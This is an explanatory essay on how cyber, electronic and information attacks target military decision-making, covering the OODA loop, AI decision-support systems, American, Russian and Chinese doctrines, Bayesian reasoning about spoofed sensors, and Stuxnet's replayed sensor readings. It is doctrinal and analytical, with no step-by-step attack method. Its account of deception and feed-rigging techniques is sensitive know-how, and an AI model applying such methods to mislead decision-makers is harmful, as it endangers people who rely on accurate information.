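# Cyber and information attacks on military decision-making, and whether AI speeds or disrupts command in a crisis

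## What is decision tempo, and why would an enemy attack it?

Command and control (C2) is the authority, people, procedures and networks through which a commander directs forces. The U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* emphasizes a designated commander's authority to direct forces toward a mission. The U.S. Marine Corps' doctrinal manual *Command and Control* (1996, reissued almost unchanged in 2018) gives more weight to people, information and a support structure of equipment, procedures and training. It also treats control as feedback. Commanders adjust their orders in response to reports, so an enemy who interferes with the reports can also affect the orders.

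Decision tempo is how quickly a force repeats the cycle of observing, deciding and acting, compared with its opponent. A decision window is the time in which a decision can still affect the outcome. For example, an order to blow up a bridge is of little use once the enemy's tanks have crossed it.

Armies therefore attack each other's C2 as well as each other's troops. If a headquarters decides too late, or its officers stop trusting their own side's reports, the tanks and aircraft under it lose much of their value even though nobody has hit them.

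### From a sighting to an order

The Marine manual opens with a fictional battle. At 11:18 on a rainy morning, two attack-helicopter crews spot an enemy mechanised column of at least battalion strength, in terrain that planners had marked as impassable. They are supposed to report it to the air support centre. But the weather is blocking the radio, the airfield is almost half an hour away, and the lead pilot expects the message to pass through several more people before it reaches the infantry, who may not believe it. So he lands beside an infantry company, whose captain is an old classmate, and soon after 11:32 they are planning an attack over a map. The captain thinks he would have taken any other pilot for crazy or lost. At 13:10, nearly two hours after the sighting, the general commanding the whole force still wants to question the pilots in person.

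A sighting like this one ordinarily goes through more stages. A sensor, which may be a pilot's eye, a radar or a satellite, produces raw data, and a person or machine turns the data into something readable, such as a position on a map. An analyst then judges how reliable the report is and compares it with others. Staff officers weigh the assessment against the state of their own units and draw up courses of action (COAs), which are alternative worked-out plans. The commander picks one, the staff write and send the order, and the unit must receive it, understand it and move.

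Some of the time goes on transmission and queues, but much of it goes on checking, because every person in the chain relies on someone else's work. The analyst has to trust the sensor, the commander has to trust an analyst who did not see the column either, and the unit has to trust that the order is genuine and that whoever wrote it knew the ground. *Command and Control Theory*, the second chapter of the Marine Corps manual, warns that each node delays and distorts what passes through it. People who see an event have a feel for how uncertain it is, which people who read about it usually lose, and an impressive display makes that loss more dangerous. In the story, a battalion commander zooms in on a digital map and orders a platoon up a small valley that looks like a perfect approach, but the lieutenant on the spot finds it choked with thorn bushes.

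Checking would catch many such errors, but it takes time. While officers gather new information, the information they already have becomes outdated and the enemy keeps moving. The Marine Corps regards this tension between reducing uncertainty and acting quickly as the fundamental challenge of command and control. An attacker exploits this tension because officers who doubt their reports spend time checking them, and any lost time leaves them more uncertain when they have to decide.

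### The OODA loop

The best-known model of this contest comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot. *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018), a posthumous edition of his briefings, describes decision-making as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. Observing is taking in information, and orienting is working out what it means. In the Marine story, the pilot observes tanks and orients when he realises that they threaten the whole offensive. The captain decides to turn and fight them. The radio calls and vehicle movements that follow are the action, which changes the situation and starts the next cycle. A large force runs many such loops at once, at different levels and speeds.

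A faster side's advantage grows with each round of decision and action. Suppose one side needs 40 minutes for a round and the other needs 60. In two hours the faster side acts three times and the slower side twice, and each time the slower side acts, it is responding to a situation that its opponent has since changed. The Marine Corps holds that even a small advantage can become decisive if a force exploits it repeatedly.

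Boyd began from air combat, where he wanted a fighter that could change speed and direction faster than its opponent could follow. He advised compressing one's own time and stretching out the adversary's, so that the adversary can no longer form a mental picture that matches events and starts to over-react and under-react. He considered orientation the most important part of the loop. It includes a person's culture, experience and inherited habits, and it shapes what they notice, which choices come to mind and how they act. In the full diagram, Boyd drew lines of "implicit guidance and control" from orientation to observation and action, because people can act on a familiar picture without stopping to deliberate, even when that picture is wrong.

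The essay *Speed versus Quickness* describes a case in which side A spends a long time building a deception and watching what side B comes to believe. B then acts fast, but in the wrong direction, and walks into the trap. Although B moved first, A had the quicker loop by Boyd's standard because it controlled the pace and shape of events. A passage by Boyd that opens *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* gives the aim as trapping the adversary in "a world of uncertainty, doubt, mistrust, confusion, disorder, fear, panic, chaos", a list that does not include lateness. Critics find the loop too general to explain much by itself, but it does distinguish between an attacker slowing a headquarters down and misleading it.

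### Cutting information off and corrupting it

An availability attack cuts off or slows information, so the victim knows something is missing. For example, the radio gives only noise, or the map stops updating. An integrity attack alters information, or makes people suspect that someone has altered it. Boyd meant both when he recommended weapons and operations that "cloud or distort" the adversary's observations.

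Availability and integrity attacks harm the victim in different ways. After an availability attack, officers can see the gap and work around it with another radio, a courier or an older map, so they mostly lose time. An integrity attack that nobody notices causes no delay, and the headquarters moves at full speed toward a bad decision. Once somebody notices, the staff loses time too, because it must recheck true reports along with false ones. An attacker can cause the same delay without tampering with any data, by convincing the staff that the position database is corrupt.

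Attackers have several means of producing these effects, and military usage sorts them by the medium they work through.

- Cyber operations work through computers and networks. An example is malicious software that wipes the servers on which a headquarters tracks its units.
- Electronic warfare works through radio waves and the rest of the electromagnetic spectrum. An example is a transmitter that drowns out the satellite signal a drone uses to find its position.
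- Information operations work on what people believe. An example is a forged message telling soldiers that their commander has fled.

Attacks through the same medium can have different effects. In electronic warfare, jamming a satellite navigation signal so that the drone cannot receive it is an availability attack, while "spoofing", or broadcasting a counterfeit signal that gives the drone a false position, is an integrity attack. Similarly, malicious software can erase a list of targets or quietly change one coordinate in it.

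The damage from an attack also depends on how the victim organises command. If every report must go to the top and every order must come back down, an attacker gains by cutting any link in the chain. The Marine Corps prefers mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates the aim and let them choose how to reach it, partly because subordinates can then carry on when communications fail.

### AI decision support

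An AI decision support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses AI to gather and interpret data, propose targets or plans, and present the results to the people who decide. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, divide the work into describing (flagging the relevant image among thousands), predicting (forecasting where enemy troops will move) and recommending (nominating a target or a course of action). A system may do one or all of these.

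*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision support software to the 1970s, when it relied on elaborate decision trees. Current systems instead learn patterns from large amounts of data. The paper says the software contributes mainly to the first three steps of Boyd's loop. Software that sorts raw intelligence and merges it into one picture supports observing and orienting, and software that generates and ranks courses of action supports deciding. Image-recognition models can pick out tanks and aircraft in live video, and vendors advertise large language models as a way to draft briefings and reports. One product, Palantir's MetaConstellation, combines satellite, radar, acoustic and social media data. Palantir says the product also answers questions in plain English and alerts users when conditions they have set occur.

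Unlike an AI decision-support system (AI-DSS), an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. It need not contain any AI, and some definitions include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish the two by how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a soldier attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by an AI-DSS causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The main safeguard with an AI-DSS is therefore the user's ability to question its output, which is a weak safeguard if the user has only two minutes to do so.

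The same machine can also be either of the two, depending on its mode. The American Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that how a force configures and commands a system can matter more than what is inside it.

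### A 60-minute cycle and a 45-minute window

An example with invented figures shows how tempo, windows and attacks interact. A drone spots an enemy missile launcher that will drive away in 45 minutes. The headquarters that receives the report needs 60 minutes to get from sighting to strike. An AI-DSS cuts 10 minutes from the analyst's work and another 10 from the staff's.

| Stage | Without AI (minutes) | With AI (minutes) |
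|---|---|---|
| Report reaches headquarters | 5 | 5 |
| Analyst identifies and checks the target | 15 | 5 |
| Staff prepare courses of action | 15 | 5 |
| Commander decides | 5 | 5 |
| Staff write and send the order | 5 | 5 |
| Unit aims, fires and hits | 15 | 15 |
| **Total** | **60** | **40** |

Without AI, the strike lands 15 minutes after the launcher has left; with AI, it lands five minutes before the launcher leaves. Saving 20 minutes lets the strike hit the launcher here, but it would have made no difference if the launcher had stayed for 30 minutes or for two hours.

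Now suppose that the enemy jams the headquarters' communications and adds a 20-minute delay. The force without AI takes 80 minutes and misses the launcher by 35 minutes instead of 15. It would have missed this launcher anyway, but the delay would also make it miss any target with a window between 60 and 80 minutes. The force with AI goes from 40 minutes back to 60, which cancels the time the software saved and makes it miss the launcher too. Any delay longer than five minutes would have caused that miss.

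An integrity attack corrupts information without lengthening the decision cycle. If the enemy changes the launcher's coordinates, the AI-aided strike still arrives on time at minute 40, but in the wrong place. If the staff then add a 10-minute check to every report because of one such attack, the cycle grows to 50 minutes and they miss the next launcher by five minutes, even if the enemy does nothing that day.

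The software also can't shorten half of the original hour, which is taken up by transmission, the commander's choice, the order and the firing itself. Even if analysis and planning were instant, the cycle would still take 30 minutes. How much time real systems save, and at which stages, has to be measured, but the example suggests asking of any claimed saving which window it lets a force meet, and how little interference would make the force miss that window again.

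### What counts as a crisis

So far the launcher has belonged to an enemy in an open war, but a crisis changes the problem. Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2007), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, define a foreign policy crisis as a situation in which a state's highest-level decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, a finite time to respond, and a high probability of military hostilities. The current edition of their dataset, the International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16* (2025), contains 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021. A crisis can also arise during a war, for instance when the military balance suddenly turns against one side.

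Every element of that definition is a perception, and information attacks target perceptions. A false warning can make leaders believe they face a deadline that does not exist. Even without an attack, the two sides may disagree about whether there is a crisis. In an earlier version of the data, covering 1918 to 1994, Hewitt and Wilkenfeld found 109 one-sided crises, in which one state believed it was in a crisis and its adversary did not.

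In an ordinary battle the enemy's intention is usually clear, and a colonel can often order a strike without asking anyone. If the same launcher is across a border in peacetime, nobody knows whether its crew is preparing to fire, taking part in an exercise or sending a signal. The decision to strike probably belongs to a president or prime minister, which adds people to the chain and minutes to the cycle, but the window is still 45 minutes. Missing that window in battle leaves one more launcher to hunt the next day, while in a crisis it may do no harm, because the launcher may never have been going to fire. A prompt strike on a false report, however, could start the war that both governments were trying to avoid.

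Boyd's advice also becomes riskier to follow. A general at war may be glad to see the enemy panic and over-react, but a government in a crisis with a nuclear-armed state has strong reasons to want the other side's leaders well informed, in touch with their forces and in no hurry.

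## How do American, Russian and Chinese doctrines plan to disrupt an enemy's decisions?

Doctrine is the principles that an armed force teaches its officers, so it gives some idea of what they would try first in a war. American, Russian and Chinese military writers all want the enemy's headquarters to decide late or badly. They differ over whether to attack the links that carry reports and orders, the data sent over those links, or the mind of the commander who reads the data.

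### From command and control warfare to ADP 3-13

In 1991 the American-led coalition opened its air campaign against Iraq by bombing command bunkers, telephone exchanges and air-defence centres. The US military then turned this approach into a doctrine called command and control warfare. A 1996 joint manual combined five tools: physical destruction, electronic warfare, deception, psychological operations and operations security (hiding one's own plans). Commanders would use all five against the enemy's command and control while protecting their own. The tools work better together because each makes up for another's weaknesses. For example, a fake landing force won't fool an enemy who can photograph it from the air, so one unit builds the decoys while another jams or shoots down the enemy's aircraft.

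American joint doctrine later absorbed command and control warfare into the broader term "information operations", and has since dropped that term too. The idea still appears in the US Army's *ADP 3-13 Information* (2023), the service's first manual devoted to information. In the foreword, Lieutenant General Milford Beagle writes that combined human, informational and physical advantages slow the enemy's decisions, raise its uncertainty and let Army forces set the tempo. Like the Marine Corps, he thinks small advantages are enough if commanders exploit them quickly.

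The manual distinguishes attacks made before the enemy decides from attacks made afterwards. Suppose an enemy general must choose where to send a reserve division. Before the choice, the Army can jam the general's drones, feed the staff a false position, or send so many false reports that the staff overlooks the true one. These methods aim to prevent, delay or alter the decision. Once the general has chosen, the Army can still attack the headquarters and networks that carry the order, so that the division moves late or stays where it is. The Army also counts on manipulated data to spread doubt among the staff.

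Command posts, sensors and fire-control radars are often what the US Army calls high-payoff targets. A successful attack on them can make many weapons ineffective without hitting each one. American planners now apply this logic to long-range missiles through "counter-C5ISRT", which covers attacks on the enemy's whole chain of command, communications, surveillance and targeting. To hit a moving ship hundreds of kilometres away, a force has to detect, identify and track it, send its position to a launcher and often correct the missile in flight. The defender can save the ship by disrupting any one of these steps, for instance by blinding a satellite or deceiving it with a decoy.

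The manual describes several drawbacks to these attacks. Jamming a radio channel also ends any eavesdropping on it, so a commander may prefer to leave a useful channel alone. Cyberattacks need authority from the Secretary of Defense and long preparation, and artillery often gets results sooner. In a crisis, the Army tells commanders to consider how precisely they can limit an attack on enemy C2, because a broad one could cause unintended escalation. It also notes that commanders may sometimes want to deter the enemy by improving its understanding of American capabilities and intentions.

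### Reflexive control: giving the enemy its premises

Russian doctrine has a much older and more ambitious theory of how to influence a commander's decisions. In the 1960s the Soviet mathematician and psychologist Vladimir Lefebvre developed reflexive control, in which one side supplies the reasons on which the other will base its decision. *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military*, by the American analyst Thomas (2004), describes it as passing an opponent specially prepared information so that the opponent voluntarily makes the decision the sender wanted.

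Reflexive control differs from ordinary deception in that it aims to produce a particular decision rather than a false belief, and the information it uses may be partly true. The controller therefore has to know how the target reasons. Colonel S. Leonenko, a Russian theorist who wrote in the 1990s, called this the target's "filter", meaning the concepts, knowledge and experience that a commander uses to tell true reports from false ones and useful from useless. The controller looks for the weak point in the filter and shapes the message to pass through it.

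Leonenko also ranked opponents by their "degree of reflex", the number of layers of the other side's thinking they take into account. A general who ignores the enemy's thinking has a degree of zero. One who predicts the enemy's next move, but assumes the enemy makes no predictions in return, has a degree of one. Suppose such a general expects the enemy to take the shortest road and puts troops there. An enemy with a degree of two foresees this, makes a noisy feint along the short road and attacks by another.

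Major General M. D. Ionov sorted the practical methods into four groups. A force can apply pressure through threats and shows of strength. It can present a false picture, for example with mock installations or "lost" documents. It can exploit the enemy's procedures for making decisions, perhaps by publishing a deliberately distorted doctrine. Finally, it can change how much time the enemy has to decide, by attacking unexpectedly or by encouraging a hasty choice based on a misleading precedent.

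Thomas illustrates the steps with an episode from Moscow in October 1993. Opponents of President Boris Yeltsin had occupied the parliament building. During a large demonstration in their support, police let the crowd overrun one of their communications posts. The authorities then used an inactive frequency to broadcast a staged conversation between two senior interior ministry officers about storming the building. One officer repeatedly gave instructions to get "the Chechen", meaning Ruslan Khasbulatov, the speaker of parliament, and to kill him if necessary. Within minutes Khasbulatov and his ally Alexander Rutskoi came out on the balcony and urged the crowd to capture the Ostankino television station, which gave Yeltsin a reason to act against them.

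If the story is accurate, the captured post mattered as much as the script, because the occupiers thought they were overhearing the police and so had less reason to doubt what they heard. But Thomas got the story from an interior ministry lieutenant, and even if the broadcast took place as described, that would not prove it caused the speech on the balcony. The two leaders faced an angry crowd and might have sent it to Ostankino anyway.

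Much of the evidence for reflexive control has the same problem. An outsider who sees a stimulus followed by a bad decision can easily assume that the controller caused the decision. Some Russians regard the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, as reflexive control that tricked the Soviet Union into ruinous spending. Thomas (2019), in *Russian Military Thought*, extends the term to an email that persuaded opposition supporters to open a file containing malicious software. A concept that covers both cases is a useful reminder to ask who benefits from a decision, but it is hard to test.

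Ionov warned that the enemy may discover an attempt at reflexive control and respond with manipulation of its own. In a study of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the Dutch marine officer de Kievit found that reflexive control mostly failed, although Russian efforts to draw attention to the Donbas seem to have helped leave Kyiv thinly defended.

### Disorganization: breaking the links

Russian officers have a second concept, disorganization, which depends much less on knowing how the enemy thinks. They define it as disrupting a command system until its troops can no longer carry out their tasks effectively. The means include artillery, jamming, malicious software and disinformation. Three Russian writers whom Thomas summarises consider killing the commander and staff the surest method.

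The same paper also grades the results on a scale of effectiveness. Above 0.7, the enemy's command collapses and it loses control of its troops. Between 0.4 and 0.7, it loses control periodically. Between 0.2 and 0.4, it exchanges less information but keeps control. Below 0.2, its system remains stable, even if the attack silences some radios.

Russian authors writing in 2016 concluded from the wars in Chechnya that success against armed groups depended largely on disorganising their command. If a group's leader was with his control group, Russian forces jammed the whole area. If he was some distance from the fighting, they also jammed particular links; another recommended option was to kill him with drones. Without direction, the fighters would become disoriented and demoralised, and Russian troops could destroy them quickly.

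Another Russian officer estimated that blocking 40 to 60 percent of an advancing conventional army's information channels could halve its advantage, for example from 6:1 to 3:1, the same effect as destroying half the army. The estimate comes from an article about methods of assessment, so it shows what Russian planners hope for but doesn't establish what jamming would achieve in battle. Even at 3:1, the attacker would still have about the ratio that planners traditionally want for an assault on prepared positions.

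Russia has assigned this task to its electronic warfare troops. According to Thomas (2020), in *Advanced Weaponry and Russian Military Art of War*, their head has said that the primary goal of electronic warfare is to disorganize enemy command and make enemy reconnaissance and weapons less effective. The military has asked each electronic warfare brigade to write a plan for doing this. Thomas connects this work with the jamming of satellite navigation in Norway and Finland during a NATO exercise in 2018, which Norwegian authorities attributed to Russia. The incident mainly shows that Russia was willing to use such equipment in peacetime, because jamming aircraft navigation falls well short of cutting a headquarters off from its forces.

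Disorganization and reflexive control can interfere with each other. A commander whose radios don't work cannot receive a false message over them, and the ruse at the White House needed a working police radio. Russian theorists do list jamming among the techniques of reflexive control, and an attacker can combine disorganization with reflexive control by silencing the sources that might expose the deception and leaving open the one that carries it. That requires far better intelligence, and much better coordination between units, than jamming everything in range.

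### System destruction warfare: paralysing the whole

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, studied the same American victory in the Gulf. Its theorists came to see modern war as a contest between "operational systems", meaning networks of sensors, headquarters, weapons and supplies. Their plan for winning that contest, called system destruction warfare, aims to paralyse the enemy's system by attacking the parts that make the rest work together, so that the PLA does not have to destroy every ship and aircraft.

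Jeffrey Engstrom's RAND study *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (2018), which draws on PLA texts, identifies four kinds of target. The PLA would attack the flow of information, for instance by jamming data links, and essential functions such as command, reconnaissance and firepower. It would also attack the structure that connects those functions, including its physical nodes, and the enemy's timing, by upsetting the sequence in which the enemy finds a target, gives orders, strikes and assesses the result.

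Timing is the least obvious of these. American combat aircraft crossing the Pacific depend on tankers that refuel them in the air. In *More than Half the Battle*, a study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Dougherty (2021) warns that China or Russia could attack the logistics networks that control where those tankers go. Many of these networks are unclassified, and contractors with weak security can log in to them. If the tankers arrive two hours late, the fighters may miss the battle even if they and their pilots are unharmed.

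CNAS wargames also showed what paralysis might look like. Chinese and Russian teams jammed the signals that American forces sent up to communications satellites. When this worked, a large joint force broke into small groups that could talk only to units within direct radio range. Each group fought with the weapons nearby, and nobody could combine ships, aircraft and ground-based missiles into one attack.

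The PLA targets people as well as machines. Its "Three Warfares" are public opinion warfare; legal warfare, which builds a legal case for Chinese actions; and psychological warfare, which tries to weaken an opponent's will and confuse its understanding. In one CNAS war game, the Chinese team released fabricated videos of Taiwan's president and military chief surrendering. It also used fake footage of PLA troops ashore to draw Taiwan's few reserves to the wrong place, a tactic that fits the Russian concept of reflexive control. PLA writers have also begun to discuss deceiving an enemy's AI.

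In 2015 China put most of its space, cyber, electronic and psychological warfare units into a single Strategic Support Force under the Central Military Commission, the body through which Xi Jinping commands the armed forces. China dissolved that force in 2024 and divided its work among space, cyber and information forces, which the Commission still controls directly.

### Where Chinese and Russian thinking meet

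Dougherty finds that the Russian and Chinese approaches share four features. Both countries want to keep a war with the United States local and limited. Both use information operations in peacetime, either to win without fighting or to prepare for a war. They plan to open a war by attacking satellites, computer networks and radio links to degrade American information and disrupt command. They are also centralising and automating their own command so that they can coordinate those opening attacks.

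Russian and Chinese doctrines differ mainly in how much weight they put on psychology. Russian theorists treat cyber operations, jamming and deception as parts of one struggle over what people perceive, and use technical means for psychological ends more readily than the Chinese. Dougherty suggests that Russia may therefore be willing to leave a hacked network running and plant false information in it, rather than use more aggressive methods that would shut it down. In a Baltic scenario, Russian teams stir up unrest in cities with large Russian populations, such as Narva in Estonia. Local security forces and NATO units hurry there, and the main Russian force takes part of eastern Latvia almost unopposed.

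The Russian teams moved quickly from jamming selected frequencies to jamming large parts of the radio spectrum, while the Chinese teams jammed more narrowly. The Russian teams accepted harm to their own communications because they expected the Americans to suffer more.

Dougherty also sees a conflict in both strategies. A government that wants a small war has reason to hold back, but its plan for winning depends on hitting American command systems early and hard. Some of those systems are in Japan or other allied countries, and attacking them could bring those countries into the war. Chinese teams in the games argued at length about whether to strike Japan. Other systems, such as the networks that track objects in space, are closely tied to nuclear warning.

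Centralised command also gives an opponent more to gain from cutting the PLA's communication links. Xi has complained of "five incapables" among some PLA officers, who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected. Close control from above and scripted opening moves make up for these failings as long as events follow the script and orders arrive. Dougherty therefore advises the United States to give up on perfect information and aim for "degradation dominance", which means functioning better than the enemy when both sides' systems are working badly.

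The evidence for this comes from unclassified writings, computer modelling and more than ten wargames set around 2030. Many of the regular players were American officers and defence analysts, so the Chinese and Russian teams probably reflected how American specialists read those countries' doctrine. The games can show that such a plan would cause the United States serious trouble, but not that Beijing or Moscow would choose it or that their forces could carry it out.

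### Links, data and minds compared

| Concept | Main target | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| American command and control warfare, now the "attack" part of ADP 3-13 | Links and data | The enemy decides late and in doubt, and its orders go astray |
| Russian disorganization | Links, headquarters and the people in them | Enemy units lose direction and stop working together |
| Russian reflexive control | The commander's reasoning | The enemy makes a decision that the attacker has chosen |
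| Chinese system destruction warfare | Links, key nodes and the timing between them | The enemy's forces survive but cannot fight as a whole |

All three countries attack all three targets to some extent, so the table shows only where each puts its emphasis. Attacks on links are attractive in practice because the attacker can often tell whether they worked. A jammed radio network goes quiet and a bombed command post burns. It is much harder to know whether a general has believed a false report, and an attacker who guesses wrong may walk into a trap the general has set.

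Reflexive control also differs from the other concepts because it fails if the enemy freezes. The controller wants the enemy to make a decision, sometimes quickly, whereas the other concepts can work even if the enemy makes none.

### Does the slower side lose?

Most of this doctrine assumes, as Boyd did, that a side that decides more slowly than its opponent will lose. Critics of the OODA loop have disputed this on several grounds.

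One objection is that deciding quickly helps little if commanders don't understand what is happening. A slower NATO force in the Baltic game might have had time to wonder why several cities had erupted at once. Commanders can also make decisions faster than they learn the results. Suppose a headquarters can make a decision every 20 minutes but needs an hour to learn whether an attack has worked. By the time it sees the result of its first decision, it has made two more, both assuming without evidence that the first was right.

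Critics also argue that mass and endurance decide many wars. In 1941 German armies moved faster than Soviet commanders could respond and took some three million prisoners. The Soviet Union raised new armies, moved factories east and won the war four years later. Boyd's theory began with air combat, where losing one exchange can kill a pilot, and it may not carry over to whole wars, in which a large country can lose many exchanges and learn from them. The historian Stephen Robinson argues in *The Blind Strategist* (2021) that Boyd's historical case relied on misleading accounts by German generals and by the British writer Basil Liddell Hart.

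Waiting can be an advantage too. In the spring of 1943 Marshal Georgy Zhukov advised Stalin to let the Germans attack first at Kursk. The Soviets had good intelligence about the German plan and used the time to lay minefields and build up reserves. The German tanks wore themselves down against these defences, and the Red Army then counter-attacked. In a crisis, waiting can also expose a false alarm.

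Boyd's defenders reply that these objections apply to a slogan about going faster and mostly not to his theory. Frans Osinga, a Dutch air force officer, argues in *Science, Strategy and War* (2007), one of the fullest studies of Boyd's thought, that Boyd cared most about orientation and adapting to change. On this reading, the NATO force that hurried to Narva had a poor loop because it misread the situation. Zhukov had a good one because he understood what the Germans would do and controlled when the decisive fighting began. The Soviet recovery after 1941 also counts as adaptation.

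Defenders can add that a faster force can wait longer before it strikes. If the missile launcher drives away after 45 minutes, a force that needs 40 minutes to strike has only five minutes to check the target again, while a force that needs 20 has 25.

This last reply is a good one if commanders spend the spare time checking, but officers whose manuals praise tempo may use it to strike 25 minutes earlier. If every winner turns out to have had the better orientation, including those who moved slowly or waited, then the appeal to orientation fits any outcome and gives little help in predicting one.

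Being slower is probably most dangerous when there is little time to decide, the faster side understands the situation roughly correctly, and the loser cannot recover. A sudden attack on Taiwan or the Baltic states could meet all three conditions, since the attacker might hold the territory before a stronger coalition has organised its response. In the CNAS games, a side gained an enormous advantage when it threw its opponent into chaos while still being able to command its own forces, and the opponent often seemed unable to recover.

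But those games covered campaigns of several days to several weeks. In more than eight of them, set in the Indo-Pacific, typical losses of ships and aircraft exceeded the combined American and Japanese losses at the battles of the Coral Sea and Midway in 1942. If neither government gave up after such losses, the outcome would come to depend on which side could replace its ships, aircraft and crews, and a faster headquarters would help much less with that.

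## How do delay, uncertainty and fear change what a commander decides?

A general's warning system might report that the army across the border is about to fire missiles at an air base. The general can strike the launchers first, protect the base or wait. An enemy who interferes with the general's information can affect this choice in three ways. Delay leaves less time to decide, uncertainty means the general can rely less on the report, and fear changes which risks seem acceptable. One attack may have all three effects, but the remedy for one can make another worse. For example, checking a second sensor reduces uncertainty but takes time.

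### Delay removes options

A delayed warning can leave a commander with no good choice, even if the commander fully believes it. Suppose missiles will land 20 minutes after a warning is sent, if the warning is true. Ground crews need 3 minutes to reach shelter, aircraft need 12 to take off, and a strike on the launchers needs 15, mostly to get permission from the capital. If jamming delays the warning by 6 minutes, the commander can no longer strike in time. If the delay is 10 minutes, the aircraft can't take off in time either, and the commander can only send the crews to shelter.

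In this case, delay makes the general less aggressive because the strike is the slowest option. If the capital had given advance authority to fire under stated conditions (predelegation), the strike might be one of the quickest.

Delay also makes reports older. If a feed runs 10 minutes late, an aircraft flying at 900 kilometres an hour may be 150 kilometres from where the screen shows it. Staff can allow for the lag if they know about it, but otherwise they will search the wrong area.

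### Uncertainty lowers the weight of a report

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how far to trust a report that may be false. Suppose the general puts the chance of an attack at 10 percent before any alarm. The sensor detects 95 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 2 percent of occasions when no attack is coming. Out of 1,000 occasions, 100 would be attacks, and the sensor would detect 95 of them. The other 900 would produce 18 false alarms. An alarm therefore means an attack in 95 cases out of 113, or 84 percent.

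Now suppose the general thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the enemy has rigged the feed to show an alarm whatever happens. Of the 100 attacks, 96 would come with an alarm, 20 from a rigged feed and 76 from a sound one. Of the 900 quiet occasions, about 194 would come with an alarm, 180 from a rigged feed and 14 from ordinary error. The chance of an attack after an alarm falls to 96 in 290, or 33 percent.

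Even a 5 percent suspicion of rigging lowers the figure from 84 to 61 percent. The drop is this large because the sensor gave false alarms only 2 percent of the time, and a 5 percent chance of rigging more than triples that rate.

| What the general knows or suspects | Chance of attack |
|---|---|
| Alarm from a trusted sensor | 84% |
| Alarm, with a 20% chance that the feed is rigged | 33% |
| The same, and an independent second sensor also gives an alarm | 96% |
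| The same, but the independent second sensor is silent | 2.5% |
| Both give an alarm, but anyone who rigged one also rigged the other | 34% |

If a second, independent sensor with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the alarm is almost certainly correct. A second alarm that comes through the same compromised network as the first adds almost no evidence, even though two alarms look more convincing than one.

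Bass and Shives, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, write in *Expanding Tactical Cyber Operations for Information-Age Warfare* (2026) that checking also takes longer the further analysts are from the source. They want American units to exploit this through "ambiguity operations", which would slow an enemy's decisions by making the enemy less sure what it is looking at.

### Suspicion can work without an attack

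In the example, the 20 percent is only the general's opinion, so the alarm loses most of its value even if nothing is wrong with the feed.

The best experimental evidence that suspicion alone is harmful comes from *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?* (Gontar, Homans and colleagues, 2018), in which 22 pilots flew a simulated approach to Munich by hand. For one group, the needle for a radio beacon swung round as if the aircraft had already passed the beacon. The other group's instruments worked normally. On one of the two measured flights, an air traffic controller told each pilot that the aircraft might be under cyberattack and forbade further radio contact. This warning was false for the group with working instruments.

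The false warning raised those pilots' average workload rating from 24 to 37 on a 100-point scale. In the 25 seconds analysed, the share of attention they gave to speed, altitude and attitude fell from 60 to 39 percent. All 11 turned at the right point without the warning and 8 did so with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Pilots who received the same warning and really were under attack had an average workload rating of 42, which was not significantly different from the 37 under the false warning.

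The same pilots flew both times, so the large difference in experience between the two groups doesn't affect the comparison between 24 and 37. The ban on radio contact may explain part of the rise, since it also took away the obvious way to check. The false warning distracted the pilots, who looked around for a fault that did not exist, but it didn't measurably reduce their trust in their instruments.

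Not warning about possible attacks also has drawbacks. Among pilots whose beacon was false, 7 of 10 turned correctly after a warning and 4 of 10 without one. That difference could also be due to chance, but workload was clearly lower with the warning.

Suspicion of deception may affect people more when some of the deception is real. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 123 professionals who test networks by breaking into them. Some participants faced 50 decoy computers alongside the 50 real ones, and some were told that the network might contain deception. Compared with participants who had neither decoys nor a warning, those who had both changed their behaviour most. An intrusion can fail for many innocent reasons, such as a faulty tool, so a warning gives people a reason to reinterpret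 ordinary failures as deception. A headquarters that has found one false report may likewise start to suspect deception behind its own routine errors.

### Stuxnet and the normal screen

A rigged feed can also make everything look normal. Stuxnet, malicious software that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, attacked the centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, the control engineer Langner (2013) found two quite different attacks in Stuxnet's code.

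The earlier version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves so that gas built up inside the centrifuges. The loop would have hidden the buildup from both the operators and their automatic alarms. The later, cruder version sped the rotors up from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes, and about a month later slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again. It suspended the normal control program without replaying old readings, so any screen that displayed rotor speed would have kept showing the last normal value.

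Iran's centrifuges broke so often that extra failures were easy to miss. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, the Institute for Science and International Security cites officials who put the normal failure rate at up to 10 percent a year. It also found that a major problem hit at least 11 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, between November 2009 and late January 2010. Langner cautions that no outsider knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, so the problems reported in 2009 could have had another cause.

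Langner argues that the attackers avoided destroying everything at once. Iran had more centrifuges in storage than in operation, and the code monitored the machines closely enough to stop before a catastrophe. He concludes that the attackers wanted to wear out the centrifuges and make the Iranians think they could not understand the control systems. Engineers who cannot explain a series of failures may blame their design, their suppliers or each other. The code is good evidence of what the attackers intended, but much weaker evidence of what the engineers at Natanz came to believe.

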